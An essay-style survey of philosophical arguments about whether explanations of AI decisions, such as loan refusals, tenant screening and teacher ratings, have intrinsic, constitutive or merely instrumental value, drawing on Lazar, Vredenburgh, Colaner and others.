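# Is AI interpretability valuable in itself or only as a means to safety?

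## The question and the positions people take

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand why an artificial intelligence (AI) system produces its outputs. The word also refers to research that tries to increase that understanding. Interpretability became a practical concern when banks, hospitals, courts and welfare offices began to rely on systems that learn their own rules from data, because even the people who build such systems often cannot tell why they produce a given output. Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, observes that most people agree explainable AI is worth having but disagree about why.

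A woman applies to a bank for a loan. A model trained on the bank's past loans gives her a low score, and the bank turns her down. She wants to know whether the bank treated her fairly and what she could do differently next time. An engineer at the bank also wants the refusal explained, but to check whether the model learned an accidental pattern in the old records. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws the same contrast between the questions of system builders and those of decision subjects, the people a system helps make decisions about. If the refusal was correct because she would not have repaid, the engineer has no fault to find. People disagree about whether the applicant still has a complaint.

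Only an explanation in a fairly demanding sense would satisfy either of them. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, defines explaining as communicating information that lets some audience reach a justified understanding, not just a feeling of having understood. The audience's purposes and abilities matter too, so a printout that serves the engineer well may explain nothing to the applicant.

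### Why learned models are opaque

Lazar traces the opacity of these systems to secrecy, complexity and inscrutability. Secrecy is the simplest cause. For example, the company Northpointe does not disclose the workings of COMPAS, its program that informs decisions on pre-trial detention in the United States. Even without secrecy, a system may be too complex for any one employee to understand. A lending system, for instance, may combine several databases, scores from outside firms and a lot of code.

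Inscrutability comes from the way the model acquires its rule. A learning algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers until the model's scores fit the records of who repaid, and those numbers are the rule, where a bank employee might have written "refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40% of income". Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, call a model inscrutable when people can't take an applicant's details and work out the score in their heads. They name four mathematical properties that determine how easy a model is to understand. A linear score rises by the same number of points for every extra £1,000 of income. A monotonic score never changes direction, so if more income ever helps, it never hurts. A continuous score has no sudden jumps. Dimensionality is the number of variables, and the more there are, the harder it is to keep their interactions in mind.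 Learned models often violate the first three conditions and use many variables, so extra income might help an applicant up to a point and hurt her beyond it, depending on dozens of other details.

One problem with inscrutable models is that people rarely foresee their mistakes. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, gives the example of Tesla's driving software, which classified a full moon as an orange traffic light and slowed cars down on the highway. Publishing the code would not have warned anyone. Disclosure removes secrecy, and expert work can reduce complexity, but an inscrutable model stays inscrutable even when everyone can look at it.

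The bank could avoid the difficulty by choosing a model that people can read. With a small decision tree, a loan officer answers a question about the applicant, follows the matching branch to the next question, and continues until reaching a refusal or an approval. This path explains the decision and cannot misdescribe it, because it consists of the steps the model followed.

A large neural network offers no such path. The usual substitute is a post hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the decision. Some methods fit a simple model to the outputs of the complex one, giving what Selbst and Barocas call a model of the model. The bank can then check whether the two agree on new applications. Other methods explain a single refusal by changing each detail of the application in turn, holding the rest fixed, and recording how far the score moves. The details that move the score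 most become the reasons in the refusal letter.

Both techniques leave a gap between the explanation and what the system actually did. Two models can agree on nearly every applicant but calculate their scores differently. Selbst and Barocas point out that a list of reasons tends to fail just where a bank would most want one. If two hundred details each shift the score a little, a full list is as unreadable as the model, and a short one is arbitrary. Applicants may also take the reasons for one refusal as a rule that holds for everybody, which isn't justified when the model is complex. Researchers use "fidelity" or "faithfulness" to mean how closely an explanation matches what the system did.

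Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to close the gap by studying what happens inside a neural network, which turns an input into an output through layers of simple calculations. They look for parts of those calculations that carry recognisable information, alter them, and see whether the output changes as their account predicts. Buijsman cites work at the AI company Anthropic that isolates parts of a network responsible for particular behaviour. Changing those parts does change the behaviour, though not always as intended, because the parts interact. For now this kind of explanation is for engineers, and a refused applicant could do very little with it.

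### Three kinds of value

Asking whether interpretability is valuable "in itself" conflates two ideas that philosophers distinguish. A thing has instrumental value if it leads to something else worth having. A smoke alarm is valuable because it saves lives, so it would be useless in a building that could not burn. A thing has intrinsic value if it is worth having for its own sake, as friendship is often thought to be.

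Constitutive value is the value something has as part of a larger whole. A hearing, for example, is part of a fair trial. If a court convicted the right person without hearing her, the verdict would be correct but the trial would not be fair, however reliable the court was. Something with only instrumental value can be replaced by anything that achieves the same result. If sprinklers prevented every death that smoke alarms prevent, the alarms would be unnecessary, but nothing else the court did could replace the hearing. The hearing's value is not quite intrinsic either, because a hearing need not be worth anything outside the trial.

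### Four positions

These distinctions yield four positions on whether interpretability is valuable in itself or only as a means. Buijsman sorts the recent literature into two camps, one focused on the outcomes of decisions and the other on the procedure, but each camp includes people who would disagree with each other about the refused applicant.

On the intrinsic view, an explanation is good for the person who receives it, regardless of its consequences. Colaner defends this view by arguing that unexplainable systems can be dehumanizing. Selbst and Barocas accept that explanation has some inherent value, connected with dignity and autonomy, but they set it aside because it does not automatically outweigh accuracy or fairness when they conflict, and because it gives little guidance about what type of explanation to provide. These problems make it difficult to derive a research programme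 or a statute from the intrinsic view.

The legitimacy view holds that explanation is part of what makes power rightful. Lazar's version is a publicity requirement, under which the governed must be able to tell whether those with power over them use it legitimately and have the right to use it. The duty to explain is then owed mainly to the political community, and explaining the lending system as a whole may satisfy it even if no applicant is told why she was refused.

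People who hold the decision-subject view see explanation as a means of helping the applicant. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh bases that right on what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is people's ability to represent their interests to decision-makers, plan around the rules and contest mistakes.

In the oversight view, explanation is also a means, but it serves the people who check a system's behaviour and can stop or correct it. The engineer is the central figure in this view. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) discusses the position of the philosopher Scott Robbins, who would direct explanations to the person who uses an algorithm, not the person it judges. Some writers say that a sufficiently reliable system needs no explanation. They agree with the oversight view that explanation is valuable as a means, but disagree on the factual question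 of whether testing alone is enough.

Technical work tends to treat explanation as a means. Zerilli writes in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* that most research on explainable AI aims to let interested parties assess whether an automated decision is justified. Such an assessment could help an applicant or an engineer.

Someone can think the bank owes the applicant an explanation without valuing explanation for its own sake. A landlord owes tenants a working smoke alarm, and they can insist on it, even though it is valuable only for the protection it gives. Vredenburgh similarly argues that decision-makers must explain because explanation is necessary to protect an important interest and the burden is tolerable. Cheon also argues for a prima facie duty, meaning one that holds unless a stronger consideration overrides it, and describes explanation throughout as instrumental to warranted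 trust and to autonomy. Conversely, understanding how a neural network works might be worth having for its own sake, as understanding a distant galaxy might, even if nobody owed it to anyone.

### The perfect-record case

We can test whether explanation matters apart from its usual benefits by imagining a case without those benefits. Suppose the bank's model never errs, by whatever standard of accuracy and fairness we choose, and will never need correction, but nobody can explain any of its outputs. Does the refused applicant, or anyone else, lose something?

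On the intrinsic view, she loses exactly what she would lose with a worse model, since the benefit never depended on catching errors. On the legitimacy view there is also a loss, but it falls on the whole community, because a bank or a government may make correct decisions while nobody can see whether its power is properly limited or authorised. If the institution can document who authorised the system, what data went into it and what rules it was meant to apply, it meets part of the publicity requirement even though the system's inner workings remain opaque.

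On the decision-subject view, the applicant has less reason to want an explanation, because she has no mistake to contest. She may still want one so that she knows what to change before she applies again, or so that she can have a say in whether the bank's standard is a good one. In both cases she would want it as a means. If a free adviser could reliably tell her how to qualify, and she had some other informed way to influence the standard, a defender of this view would have little reason left to ask for an explanation.

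On the oversight view, nobody loses anything if a system that works well can't be explained. Cheon compares such a system to a pill whose mechanism nobody knows. If trials have proved the pill safe and effective, and people know when to take it and when not to, no one needs to explain how it works. Buijsman thinks that concern for outcomes usually favours explanation, but concedes that it gives no reason to reject an opaque system that produces better results than an explainable process, even though people have trouble supervising it.

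Intuitions about this case can mislead in either direction. A bank learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid, so no one could observe a perfect record in lending. Readers who feel that the applicant has been wronged may therefore be doubting the record, which is not evidence that interpretability is valuable in itself. Readers who feel that nothing is missing may be picturing a medical scan, but Lazar notes that medicine is special because trials can measure accuracy and doctors and patients mostly want the same thing. The case tests the intrinsic and legitimacy views only if readers accept the stipulated record and picture an institution whose interests differ from the applicant's.

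### Three kinds of explanation

The four positions also call for different things under the name of explanation. Vredenburgh distinguishes three kinds, and the loan can illustrate each.

A causal explanation describes what caused the refusal. The applicant's debts were high relative to her income, which pulled her score below the bank's threshold. A normative explanation gives the reasons that justify the decision. Here the reasons might be that people with such debts often fail to repay, and that a lender may properly refuse loans likely to end in default. An intentional explanation gives the reasons the decider acted on. Perhaps the loan officer refused because she trusted the score, or because her manager had told her never to override it.

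In a well-run bank the three fit together, but they don't have to. Suppose the model gave the low score because of the applicant's postcode. The bank could still cite her debts as a sound justification for refusing her, but that justification would not describe what happened. Similarly, a causal explanation may not show whether a decision was justified. Selbst and Barocas distinguish inscrutable models from nonintuitive ones, in which people can see the statistical relationship but cannot make sense of it. If the bank truthfully reported that it refused the applicant because of what she usually eats for breakfast, she would know the cause but not whether it was a good reason.

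Intentional explanations raise a further problem when no officer is involved. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, argues that the usual moral motives for wanting explanations ask for something that is difficult, perhaps impossible, to get from an automated system. The managers' reasons for buying the model are not reasons for refusing this applicant. How much this matters depends on the position. An engineer can work with a causal explanation alone, provided it is faithful to the model. Vredenburgh thinks that people need causal explanations to plan, and normative ones to contest a decision or influence a rule. Someone who wants explanation as a mark of respect may want the deciding agent's own reasons, which an automated system is least able to supply.

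### What could count as evidence

No measurement shows directly that something is valuable for its own sake, so each kind of evidence bears on only part of the dispute. Philosophers can hold results fixed in an argument, as in the perfect-record case, and such arguments are the main support for the intrinsic and legitimacy views. But they depend on judgements about cases, and not everyone shares those judgements. Surveys and choice experiments can show how widely the judgements are shared and whether people would give up accuracy to get an explanation. Even if most people want explanations, they could be mistaken about why explanations matter.

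Experiments on decision-making test whether explanation works as a means. If loan officers who receive explanations catch no more errors than officers who do not, that removes one oversight reason for requiring those explanations but does not count against the intrinsic view. The fault may still lie with the particular explanations tested, which may not have improved the officers' understanding of the model. Tests of fidelity matter on all four positions, because a false account of a refusal does not explain it to an applicant, a citizen or an engineer.

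The practice of safety researchers can show what they use interpretability for when they have a system to check, and whether other methods do the same job with less effort. That comparison matters a great deal if explanation is a means, and much less if it is valuable in itself. Law shows which duties to explain societies have been willing to impose, on whom, and with what burdens. But a statute that entitles an applicant to reasons does not settle why she should have them, since a legislature can require explanations to prevent harm, as it does with smoke alarms.

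## Arguments that explanation is owed whatever its results

If a bank with a flawless model should still explain its loan refusals, the reason cannot depend on accuracy. Philosophers have proposed several other reasons, and they disagree about whether the applicant, the loan officer who passes on the decision, or the public loses out when nobody can explain it. Assuming a flawless model rules out errors, but an explanation can have other effects, such as peace of mind or a say in how the bank behaves. An argument can therefore hold even for a flawless model and still treat explanation as a means to one of these effects.

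### Dehumanization

Colaner claims that unexplainable systems can be dehumanizing. He gives three arguments, from participation, knowledge and actualization, and holds that each succeeds without the others. Among other works, he cites Kafka's *The Trial*, in which a man is prosecuted without learning the charge, and the Sixth Amendment to the US Constitution, which gives defendants the right to know the accusation against them. Guilty defendants have that right too, so a complaint about opacity could remain even when no one doubts the verdict.

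The argument from participation can plausibly be reconstructed as starting from the premise that people are entitled to take part in decisions that shape their lives. Nobody can take part in a decision without access to its grounds. A bank that uses an unexplainable system to decide on a loan therefore excludes the applicant and treats her like an object, which has no say in what happens to it. She is excluded just as completely if the system is always right. But a defender of the argument has to say what taking part would mean when nothing the applicant says should change the decision. If the bank could include her in some other way, perhaps by giving borrowers a vote on its lending standards, explanation would only be a means to inclusion. If inclusion consists in exchanging reasons, explanation has constitutive value because it is part of inclusion, as a hearing is part of a fair trial.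 In both cases, its value depends on its connection to inclusion.

The argument from knowledge could start from Aristotle's remark that all human beings by nature desire to know. Understanding what happens to us would then be worth wanting for its own sake, and part of a fully human life. We cannot have that understanding when a system is unexplainable. This argument comes closest to showing intrinsic value, because the worth of understanding does not depend on what the applicant could do with it. It has more trouble showing that the bank wrongs her. No one would call her dehumanized for taking a pill without knowing why it works. The difference seems to be that in the bank's case, other people chose to decide her future in a way she could not understand. Her complaint is then about how they treated her, which the value of knowledge does not explain.

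Actualization means realising one's potential. Here a defender could argue that people flourish by exercising their capacity to reason and judge, and that unexplainable decisions give them no chance to do so. A single bank that made flawless decisions without explaining them would hardly stunt anybody. But if the hospital, the employer and the court all did the same, people might receive correct decisions all their lives and never have occasion to think about any of them. Greater accuracy would not reduce that harm, but the harm would still be an effect of opacity on people's development. Explanation would therefore be valuable as a means, and any other activity that exercised their judgement equally well could replace it.

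Colaner claims only that opacity can dehumanize people. Opacity alone is not enough, since few people feel diminished by a spam filter they don't understand. The stakes or the relationship between the parties must make the difference.

### Understanding one's own situation

In 2015 an accident left Mikhail Arroyo unable to speak, walk or care for himself. His mother, Carmen, wanted to bring him home to her apartment. Her building's manager screened him with CrimSAFE, a program CoreLogic sells to landlords. The program reported a disqualifying criminal record but did not give the date, nature or outcome of any charge. Mikhail had no criminal convictions. The manager turned him away, though neither the manager nor Carmen knew what was in the record.

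Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, argue that she suffered a wrong beyond the refusal itself. They distinguish practical agency, the ability to act on one's plans and values, from cognitive agency, the ability to understand important parts of one's life and decide what to make of them. In their view, treating people as autonomous includes taking seriously their ability to make sense of the world and their place in it. They argue that denying someone information about a system with power over her life obstructs this ability, much as a lie would. The comparison draws on the philosopher Thomas Hill, who argues that a lie told to spare someone's feelings wrongs her even if it doesn't change what she does. Rubel, Castro and Pham conclude that people have a claim to the information, although stronger considerations can override it.

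The claim arises whenever the stakes are high, and it is stronger if the system purports to judge people on matters for which they are responsible, as a criminal record check does. Rubel and colleagues' parallel principle for practical agency applies only where information would help the person correct or soften the effects of a decision, and it gains strength when the system makes errors. The cognitive principle doesn't require the information to be useful in this way, and it doesn't gain strength from errors, so Mikhail's mother would have had just as strong a claim to understand the refusal if his record had been accurate and the refusal correct.

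The principle protects her understanding. If a journalist had uncovered the reasons, CoreLogic's own account would have added little. Explanation is therefore a means here too, but the understanding it serves needs no further result to justify it, and few other things could provide that understanding.

The comparison with lying is the weakest part of the argument. A liar controls what someone thinks by giving her a false belief, whereas a person who gets no explanation at least knows that she lacks one. In the perfect-record case, nobody is hiding anything, because nobody can explain the output. Rubel and colleagues could answer that the bank is responsible for this ignorance because it chose an opaque model when it could have chosen a readable one. That answer works only if a readable model would have been good enough to use.

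Cognitive agency also calls for less information than acting on an explanation, which may require technical detail. To judge what had happened, Arroyo needed to know that an automated system had checked her son, that such systems have serious limitations and little regulation, which factors mattered most, and that nobody had considered his present condition. A company could say most of this about a large neural network without understanding its inner workings, but it would need a sufficiently faithful explanation of the network's output to say reliably which factors mattered most.

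Rubel and colleagues accept that personal stakes do not account for every claim to information. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found that Google searches for names associated with Black people were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. White users had little personally at stake, but Rubel and colleagues hold that they too had a claim to know about this, because citizens have to judge whether powerful institutions treat people properly.

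### Power and publicity

Lazar bases the whole duty to explain on that role of citizens. His argument for the publicity requirement runs as follows:

1. Except where something extremely important is at stake, power over others is permissible only if the powerful keep to proper limits and have the right to exercise it.
2. The powerful meet these conditions only if members of the political community can tell that they do.
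3. When the powerful rely on computer systems, people can tell only if the powerful can explain how those systems contribute to decisions.
4. The powerful must therefore be able to explain their systems to the political community.

Lazar's argument depends mainly on the claim that legitimacy requires people to be able to recognise it. He supports this by imagining a state that pursues only justified goals, but whose citizens have no possible way of telling whether it keeps to its limits or has the right to govern. He thinks it almost true by definition that such a state is not legitimate. Even if its officials treat like cases alike and never exceed their powers, citizens could not hold them to account, because nobody would notice a breach. That reason is much weaker if breaches never happen, but Lazar has others that do not depend on the possibility of error.

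One argument concerns equality. Officials have power over citizens, and citizens restore the balance by limiting what officials may do. Lazar argues that social relations consist partly in how the people involved understand them, so citizens who cannot tell whether the state treats them as equals are not the equals of those who govern them. A sceptic could reply that they are equals who cannot be sure of it, just as a child may have loving parents and be unable to tell. On that view, the secret state deprives its citizens of something valuable but may still be legitimate.

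Lazar's further reason for requiring explanation concerns authority. In his example, a town uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random. The computer notifies each one and keeps no record. The next day, a constable orders a passer-by to pick up litter that she did not drop. He really was appointed, but neither he nor anyone else can prove it. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him authority. A police officer who leaves her badge at home is still a police officer, but the difference is that her station could confirm her appointment. The example makes a good case for requiring proof of authority, but it doesn't show that the proof must include an account of how the computer made its choice.

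Lazar's argument from self-determination bears more directly on inscrutable models. He imagines someone who makes every decision by horoscope and, by luck, does well. She governs her own life less than a person who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. A community that leaves its decisions to a model nobody understands is in a similar position. The comparison is imperfect, because the perfect model does not succeed by chance, and a community that chose it on good evidence of its reliability would at least understand why it was relying on it. Lazar replies that people who care only about results would also have to welcome a wise and benign dictator. This gives readers who would overthrow the dictator a reason to accept his argument, though anyone who would not can consistently reject it.

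If this is why explanation matters, the powerful owe it mainly to the people whose authorisation they need. An army that uses AI against an enemy doesn't owe the enemy an account of its decisions, since giving one would defeat the army's purpose. But it does owe one to the representatives of the civilians for whom it fights, in a secure setting if necessary. Similarly, when an official at home makes a correct decision without having the right to make it, the person affected may have no complaint about the result, but everyone else can still object.

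The explanation then has to suit a reasonably competent citizen, and officials need only be able to give it when someone asks. Lazar wants a record of the system's rules, data and authorisation, and also wants to know whether small changes in the input would reverse a decision and who is responsible for it. Australia's Robodebt system sent out thousands of notices demanding repayment of welfare benefits, and a lawsuit later revealed that it averaged people's incomes under a rule it should not have applied. Discovering this did not require looking inside a neural network. Lazar also wants to know whether a model relies on features that matter to the decision, which is much harder to establish when the model is inscrutable. His argument therefore supports making documentation and auditing a high priority and giving research on the internal workings of models a more limited role.

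Officials who apply the law to individuals face a stricter version of the requirement. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues that a just state must treat its citizens as equals and that they must be able to see that it does. For courts and agencies, this plausibly means giving accessible reasons that connect each decision to the law and the facts of the case. A judge who convicts by tossing a coin acts wrongly even if the defendant is guilty. Suppose the police fine drivers because a model associates their type of car with speeding, and every driver the model picks really was speeding. The fines are all correct, but no driver has received a reason that concerns her own driving. Explaining the model would only reveal that no such reason existed. This argument therefore limits which systems the state may use, as well as what it must disclose about them. Its defenders can still accept an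 opaque model if officials publicly justify introducing it and people can appeal to a body that does not use one.

### Reciprocity and a fair hearing

Brand and Nannini (2023), in *Does Explainable AI Have Moral Value?*, argue that a moral duty can bind two people only if each could take the other's place and would accept the same reasons there. A business owner who insists that the bank judge her loan application on its merits must accept that, if she were the banker, an applicant could insist on the same. A machine cannot trade places with an applicant, so this mutual relationship has to hold between the applicant and the loan officer. An officer who does not know the grounds for the AI's recommendation can give the applicant no reason beyond the recommendation itself, and she becomes an instrument of the machine. An explanation lets her examine those grounds and adopt them as her own or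 reject them.

This reasoning doesn't depend on the model making mistakes, yet Brand and Nannini describe the value of explanation as instrumental. Explanation keeps the officer a moral agent, and the applicant benefits only if the officer shares what she learns. The perfect-record case also poses a difficulty, because the officer could give as her reason that the model has never been wrong. She understands that reason and could accept it if she were the applicant. Doctors rely on laboratory tests in a similar way. To rule that reason out, Brand and Nannini would have to add that reasons must be about the applicant and not just the reliability of the method.

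A bank could also protect reciprocity by giving the model a smaller role. Buijsman recommends arrangements in which people can explain the final decision without referring to the opaque system that helped them make it. The officer would then have her own reasons for the decision, even though the model would be no more interpretable than before.

Taylor doubts more generally that it makes sense to seek reasons from machines. In a passage reproduced on the blog Downes.ca, Taylor argues that asking for reasons treats the source of a decision as a rational being, and that treating a machine this way makes as little sense as blaming a tree for dropping a branch on a car. This is an objection to the view that the model itself should show respect. Brand and Nannini can accept it, since they expect reciprocity only from people.

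In *Procedural justice and the law* (2018), as Buijsman reports, Meyerson and Mackenzie hold that defendants must have the opportunity to speak and present evidence even when the court could reach the right result without hearing them. On their relational account, a procedure matters morally because of the relationship between the people involved. In outline, officials applying the law must treat citizens as people whose views count, and refusing to hear someone fails to do so whatever the verdict, so fairness requires a hearing.

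The argument supports hearings, in which the citizen informs the official, and it needs another step to support explanations, which go the other way. One such step is that a defendant cannot answer a case she does not know, and cannot tell whether anyone listened unless she learns the reasons for the verdict. Courts hear even defendants whose guilt a recording has put beyond doubt, and few people think they should stop. This suggests that a hearing can matter even in the perfect-record case, where it could not change the result and might seem to be only for show. A critic can reply that the defendant's hearing may still affect her sentence, so the example does not rule out every practical purpose.

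The relational account also draws on psychological research into whether people feel fairly treated. *Why Care About Fair Legal Procedures* (Blog of the APA, 2024) raises the question of why society should foster a perception of fairness when it could aim at fairness itself. Meyerson replies that society has a general duty to promote people's capacity for self-respect. But this makes the procedure a means to self-respect, and a considerate but false explanation might protect an applicant's self-respect as well as a true one. Meyerson, Mackenzie and MacDermott, in *Procedural Justice and Relational Theory*, accept that findings about perception need support from a moral theory of why procedures matter. Such a theory could require that people's sense of standing rest on how officials really treat them, which would rule out the false explanation.

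### Whether anything else would do

All these arguments face the objection that decision-makers can show respect without explaining anything. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) argue in *What we owe to decision-subjects* that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which govern what they believe and how they act. Relying on an opaque system sometimes violates these duties, and that counts heavily against using one. But if consideration is the basic duty, a bank that properly weighed a loan applicant's circumstances may have respected her even if it told her nothing. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) are more sceptical, arguing in *No right to an explanation* that in most cases such a right is superfluous, impossible to satisfy or not the best way to secure what its supporters want. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable policies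 elsewhere.

A defender of constitutive value might respond with an example. The bank invites the refused applicant to a meeting, where a courteous officer listens carefully for an hour and then declines to tell her why the bank refused. Many people would find this more insulting than a form letter. But the officer seems to be keeping something back. If the officer said honestly that nobody knew why the model gave a low score, but that it had never been wrong, the insult would be much smaller. Much of the disrespect therefore seems to lie in withholding reasons that exist, which supports a strong duty not to keep explanations secret and a weaker one to choose models that people can explain.

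Another objection, which applies mainly to Lazar, is that experts could examine the system and report to everybody else. He partly accepts this, since he allows representatives to receive explanations on the public's behalf. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, warns that the experts then acquire power of their own. They decide what to translate and what to leave out, and they often work for the companies that built the system, so neither officials nor citizens can easily challenge them. A perfect record would not solve this, because the public would have only the experts' word for it. A community could depend less on these experts by appointing rival auditors and publishing their disagreements, but citizens would still need some way to judge the auditors.

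One objection is that giving people an explanation they cannot understand does not show them respect. This is correct, but it implies that institutions owe people something more useful than disclosure, rather than nothing. Pamuk points out that disclosures about a model's parameters give lay people too much technical detail and too little help in interpreting it. Pamuk proposes that governments instead justify the whole system by explaining why they set it up to optimise a particular measure, how well it does so, and who gains and loses from it.

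Under its 2025 "Catch and Revoke" policy, the US State Department used an AI tool to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups, and revoked visas without showing the students any evidence. A list of the phrases the tool treats as suspicious might tell a student what had counted against her. But the public would need a different kind of explanation to judge whether the tool's criteria were acceptable, even if it applied them perfectly.

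A system-level justification is less useful to someone like Carmen Arroyo, who wants to understand what happened to her own family. She needs a simple, true account of the particular decision, and there may be no such account for an inscrutable model. A simple story that misdescribes the model would leave Arroyo in the same position as the person who is told a kind lie. Someone who takes cognitive agency seriously must therefore settle for a partial explanation with its gaps clearly marked, or oppose using the model where the stakes are high.

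Human decision-makers are often opaque too, and they may invent their explanations afterwards. Lazar answers that institutions can explain decisions without knowing anyone's private motives, by showing which procedures officials followed, what evidence they used and whether they had the authority to decide. This defends his own argument, but it gives less support to the demand that an individual learn the true reasons she was refused, which people may fail to meet as often as machines do.

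### Private firms and general-purpose models

The bank in the running example is a private company, and not all the arguments apply to it equally well. Meyerson and Mackenzie write about government officials, so anyone who applies their account to a lender has to show that its relationship to its customers is similar to that of officials to the public. The claims about dehumanization and cognitive agency depend on what happens to the person, so they apply as readily to a landlord or an employer as to a court. Brand and Nannini's main example involves a bank.

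Lazar sorts the cases by how the community has authorised the power. A government agency acts in the public's name. A private company may also govern on the public's behalf, as online platforms do when they enforce copyright law, and then much the same standards apply to it. An ordinary firm in a market acts only with the public's permission. It must be able to show that it has that permission, but the full standards of fair procedure may not bind it. A typical lender falls into this last group, so the publicity argument is weaker for the refused loan than for a refused visa.

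Firms may reply that their customers agreed to the terms. Lazar doubts that such consent settles much, because people often have no reasonable alternative to a service, and because the data they share can reveal things about others who never agreed. In *Why a Right to an Explanation of Algorithmic Decision-Making Should Exist*, Kim and Routledge reject the idea that informed consent is complete once a customer has agreed, and base a right to explanation on trust between the company and the people whose data it uses. On this view, customers can have a claim to explanation even if the company does not govern anybody.

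These arguments apply less clearly to general-purpose AI models. A chatbot that suggests a recipe makes no decision about anyone that would need explaining. If a bank uses the same model to score loan applicants, the arguments about the individual apply to the bank, as they would with any other scoring system. The publicity argument can also apply to the model's developer. Lazar observes that the head of Northpointe could influence bail decisions in many jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt one understanding of fairness over another. A developer whose model serves thousands of institutions may have similar influence on a larger scale. Lazar's definition of power also includes the ability to shape what people believe and want.

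By that reasoning, the developer owes the public an explanation of which values it tried to build into the model and who chose them. It could give this explanation without any progress in mechanistic interpretability. The public would also need to know whether the model behaves as intended. None of these moral arguments can settle how much citizens can learn about that from testing alone, because that is a factual question.

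## The argument that people need explanations to defend their interests

In 2009 Washington, D.C. introduced IMPACT, a system for rating teachers that it used in deciding whom to fire. The underlying model was complex and proprietary, and teachers could find nobody to explain why the city had dismissed them. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how officials could justify judging people by a measure they could not explain. Vredenburgh describes this case in *The Right to Explanation*. A dismissed teacher may care about her dignity, but she also needs an explanation for practical reasons. Without one, she can't easily show that her score is wrong, argue that the measure is a poor one, or work out what to do differently in her next job. Vredenburgh bases the right to explanation on needs like these.

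### From an interest to a right

Vredenburgh takes her account of rights from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that a right limits what people or institutions may choose to do and is justified because the results would be unacceptable without it. A proposed right must pass three tests, and her argument fails if a right to explanation fails any of them. The right must protect an important and widely shared interest that is under threat. It must be necessary, meaning that it protects the interest better than the alternatives would. Its burdens must also be tolerable, so that nobody, including the decision-makers who bear them, could reasonably reject the right.

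The interest at stake is informed self-advocacy, which combines the abilities to have a say in the rules, plan around them and contest mistakes. These abilities support each other. For example, spending two years paying off debts to qualify for a mortgage makes sense only if the bank will still apply the same rules at the end and will correct any mistake it makes in reading the file.

On this account, people have the interest because they live under large organisations in which authority is unequal and knowledge is scattered, not simply because they are human. A bank's head office, for example, sets lending rules while knowing little about applicants' lives, and the applicants do not know the rules. The imbalance would matter less if people could easily leave, so Vredenburgh limits the right to hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid. Some private firms qualify because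 they control goods that people need for a fair chance in life. A bank can therefore owe explanations even though it forces nobody to borrow, whereas Lazar's publicity argument applies only weakly to an ordinary lender.

She ties the interest to legitimacy and fairness. Most people accept that a state may punish someone only if that person had the chance to learn the law and obey it. Similarly, competition for scarce jobs is fair only if the competitors are about equally able to find out what it takes to get one. An institution that keeps people from defending their interests therefore does them a disservice and weakens its own claim to their compliance.

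In this argument, explanation is purely a means, but one the decision subject is entitled to. Vredenburgh describes a claim right, which lets its holder demand something that another party must provide. If the bank were merely free to explain, it could choose who heard its reasons. The bank also cannot meet its duty by explaining the model only to its own engineers. Their improvements might leave the applicant with fewer mistakes to contest, but would not help her plan or give her any say over the rules.

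### Whether evidence would be enough

The necessity test is the hardest to pass, because people sometimes defend themselves successfully without any explanation. In 2012 and 2013 Kyle Behm applied for a series of low-skill service jobs for which he was qualified. All the applications involved a personality test, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result. Behm had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder about eighteen months before, and his father Roland suspected that the tests screened out people with mental illness. ABA Journal's *Do job personality tests discriminate?* reports that Roland Behm, a former in-house lawyer, filed charges with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces laws against job discrimination. The agency added his complaints against two of the companies, Kroger and PetSmart, to an existing investigation.

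No employer had explained anything to Behm. A little evidence from a friend was enough to start a legal complaint, and evidence is easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh asks in response what would have happened to other applicants like Behm whose fathers were not lawyers. She thinks most would never have complained, because it takes some expertise to see that a particular fact is objectionable. In her example, an applicant learns that an employer rejected her because of her credit score, but she may not know that the employer treats the score as a sign of trustworthiness, or that there is little reason to think it is one. The applicant can challenge the decision only when she hears the supposed reason for using the score.

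This shows that bare facts are often useless to people who are not experts. It doesn't quite show that they need an explanation from the employer, since a free legal adviser with only the information Roland Behm had might have helped the other applicants as he helped his son. Regulators can also find discrimination without waiting for an applicant to notice it. In a separate case, the EEOC (2018) announced an agreement with the electronics retailer Best Buy over personality tests that the agency believed had disadvantaged applicants by race and national origin, after one of its former commissioners brought a charge. But the investigation covered hiring between 2003 and 2010, so an applicant wrongly rejected in 2003 would have waited fifteen years for the outcome.

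Vredenburgh allows for this kind of enforcement. She approves of how US discrimination law requires employers to justify their methods when statistical patterns look suspicious, and she does not claim that every employer owes every rejected applicant an explanation. The Behm case therefore supports a conditional duty to explain, combined with expert help, more clearly than a right to an explanation of every rejection.

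### What decision-makers owe

Vredenburgh works out what the right includes by asking what information people would need for each of the three abilities. To influence a rule or contest its application, they need to know what it is and the main reasons for it. In 2017, for example, the US Federal Communications Commission invited comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the policy that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. Someone who was asked only whether to keep the policy would have had little idea what to consider. Knowing the proposed rule and the reasons for it would have given her something to agree or disagree with.

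People also need causal information to plan. Vredenburgh wants institutions to tell them what generally causes the outcome that the rule is meant to select for. A bank might say that it favours applicants whose debts are small relative to their income, because heavy debts often lead to default, and add what tends to help borrowers with heavy debts repay. It would not have to explain how the model produced this applicant's score. Vredenburgh draws on the philosopher Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing the general rule that connects a program's inputs to its outputs, knowing how the code carries out that rule, and knowing what happened on a particular run. The right requires only knowledge of the general rule.

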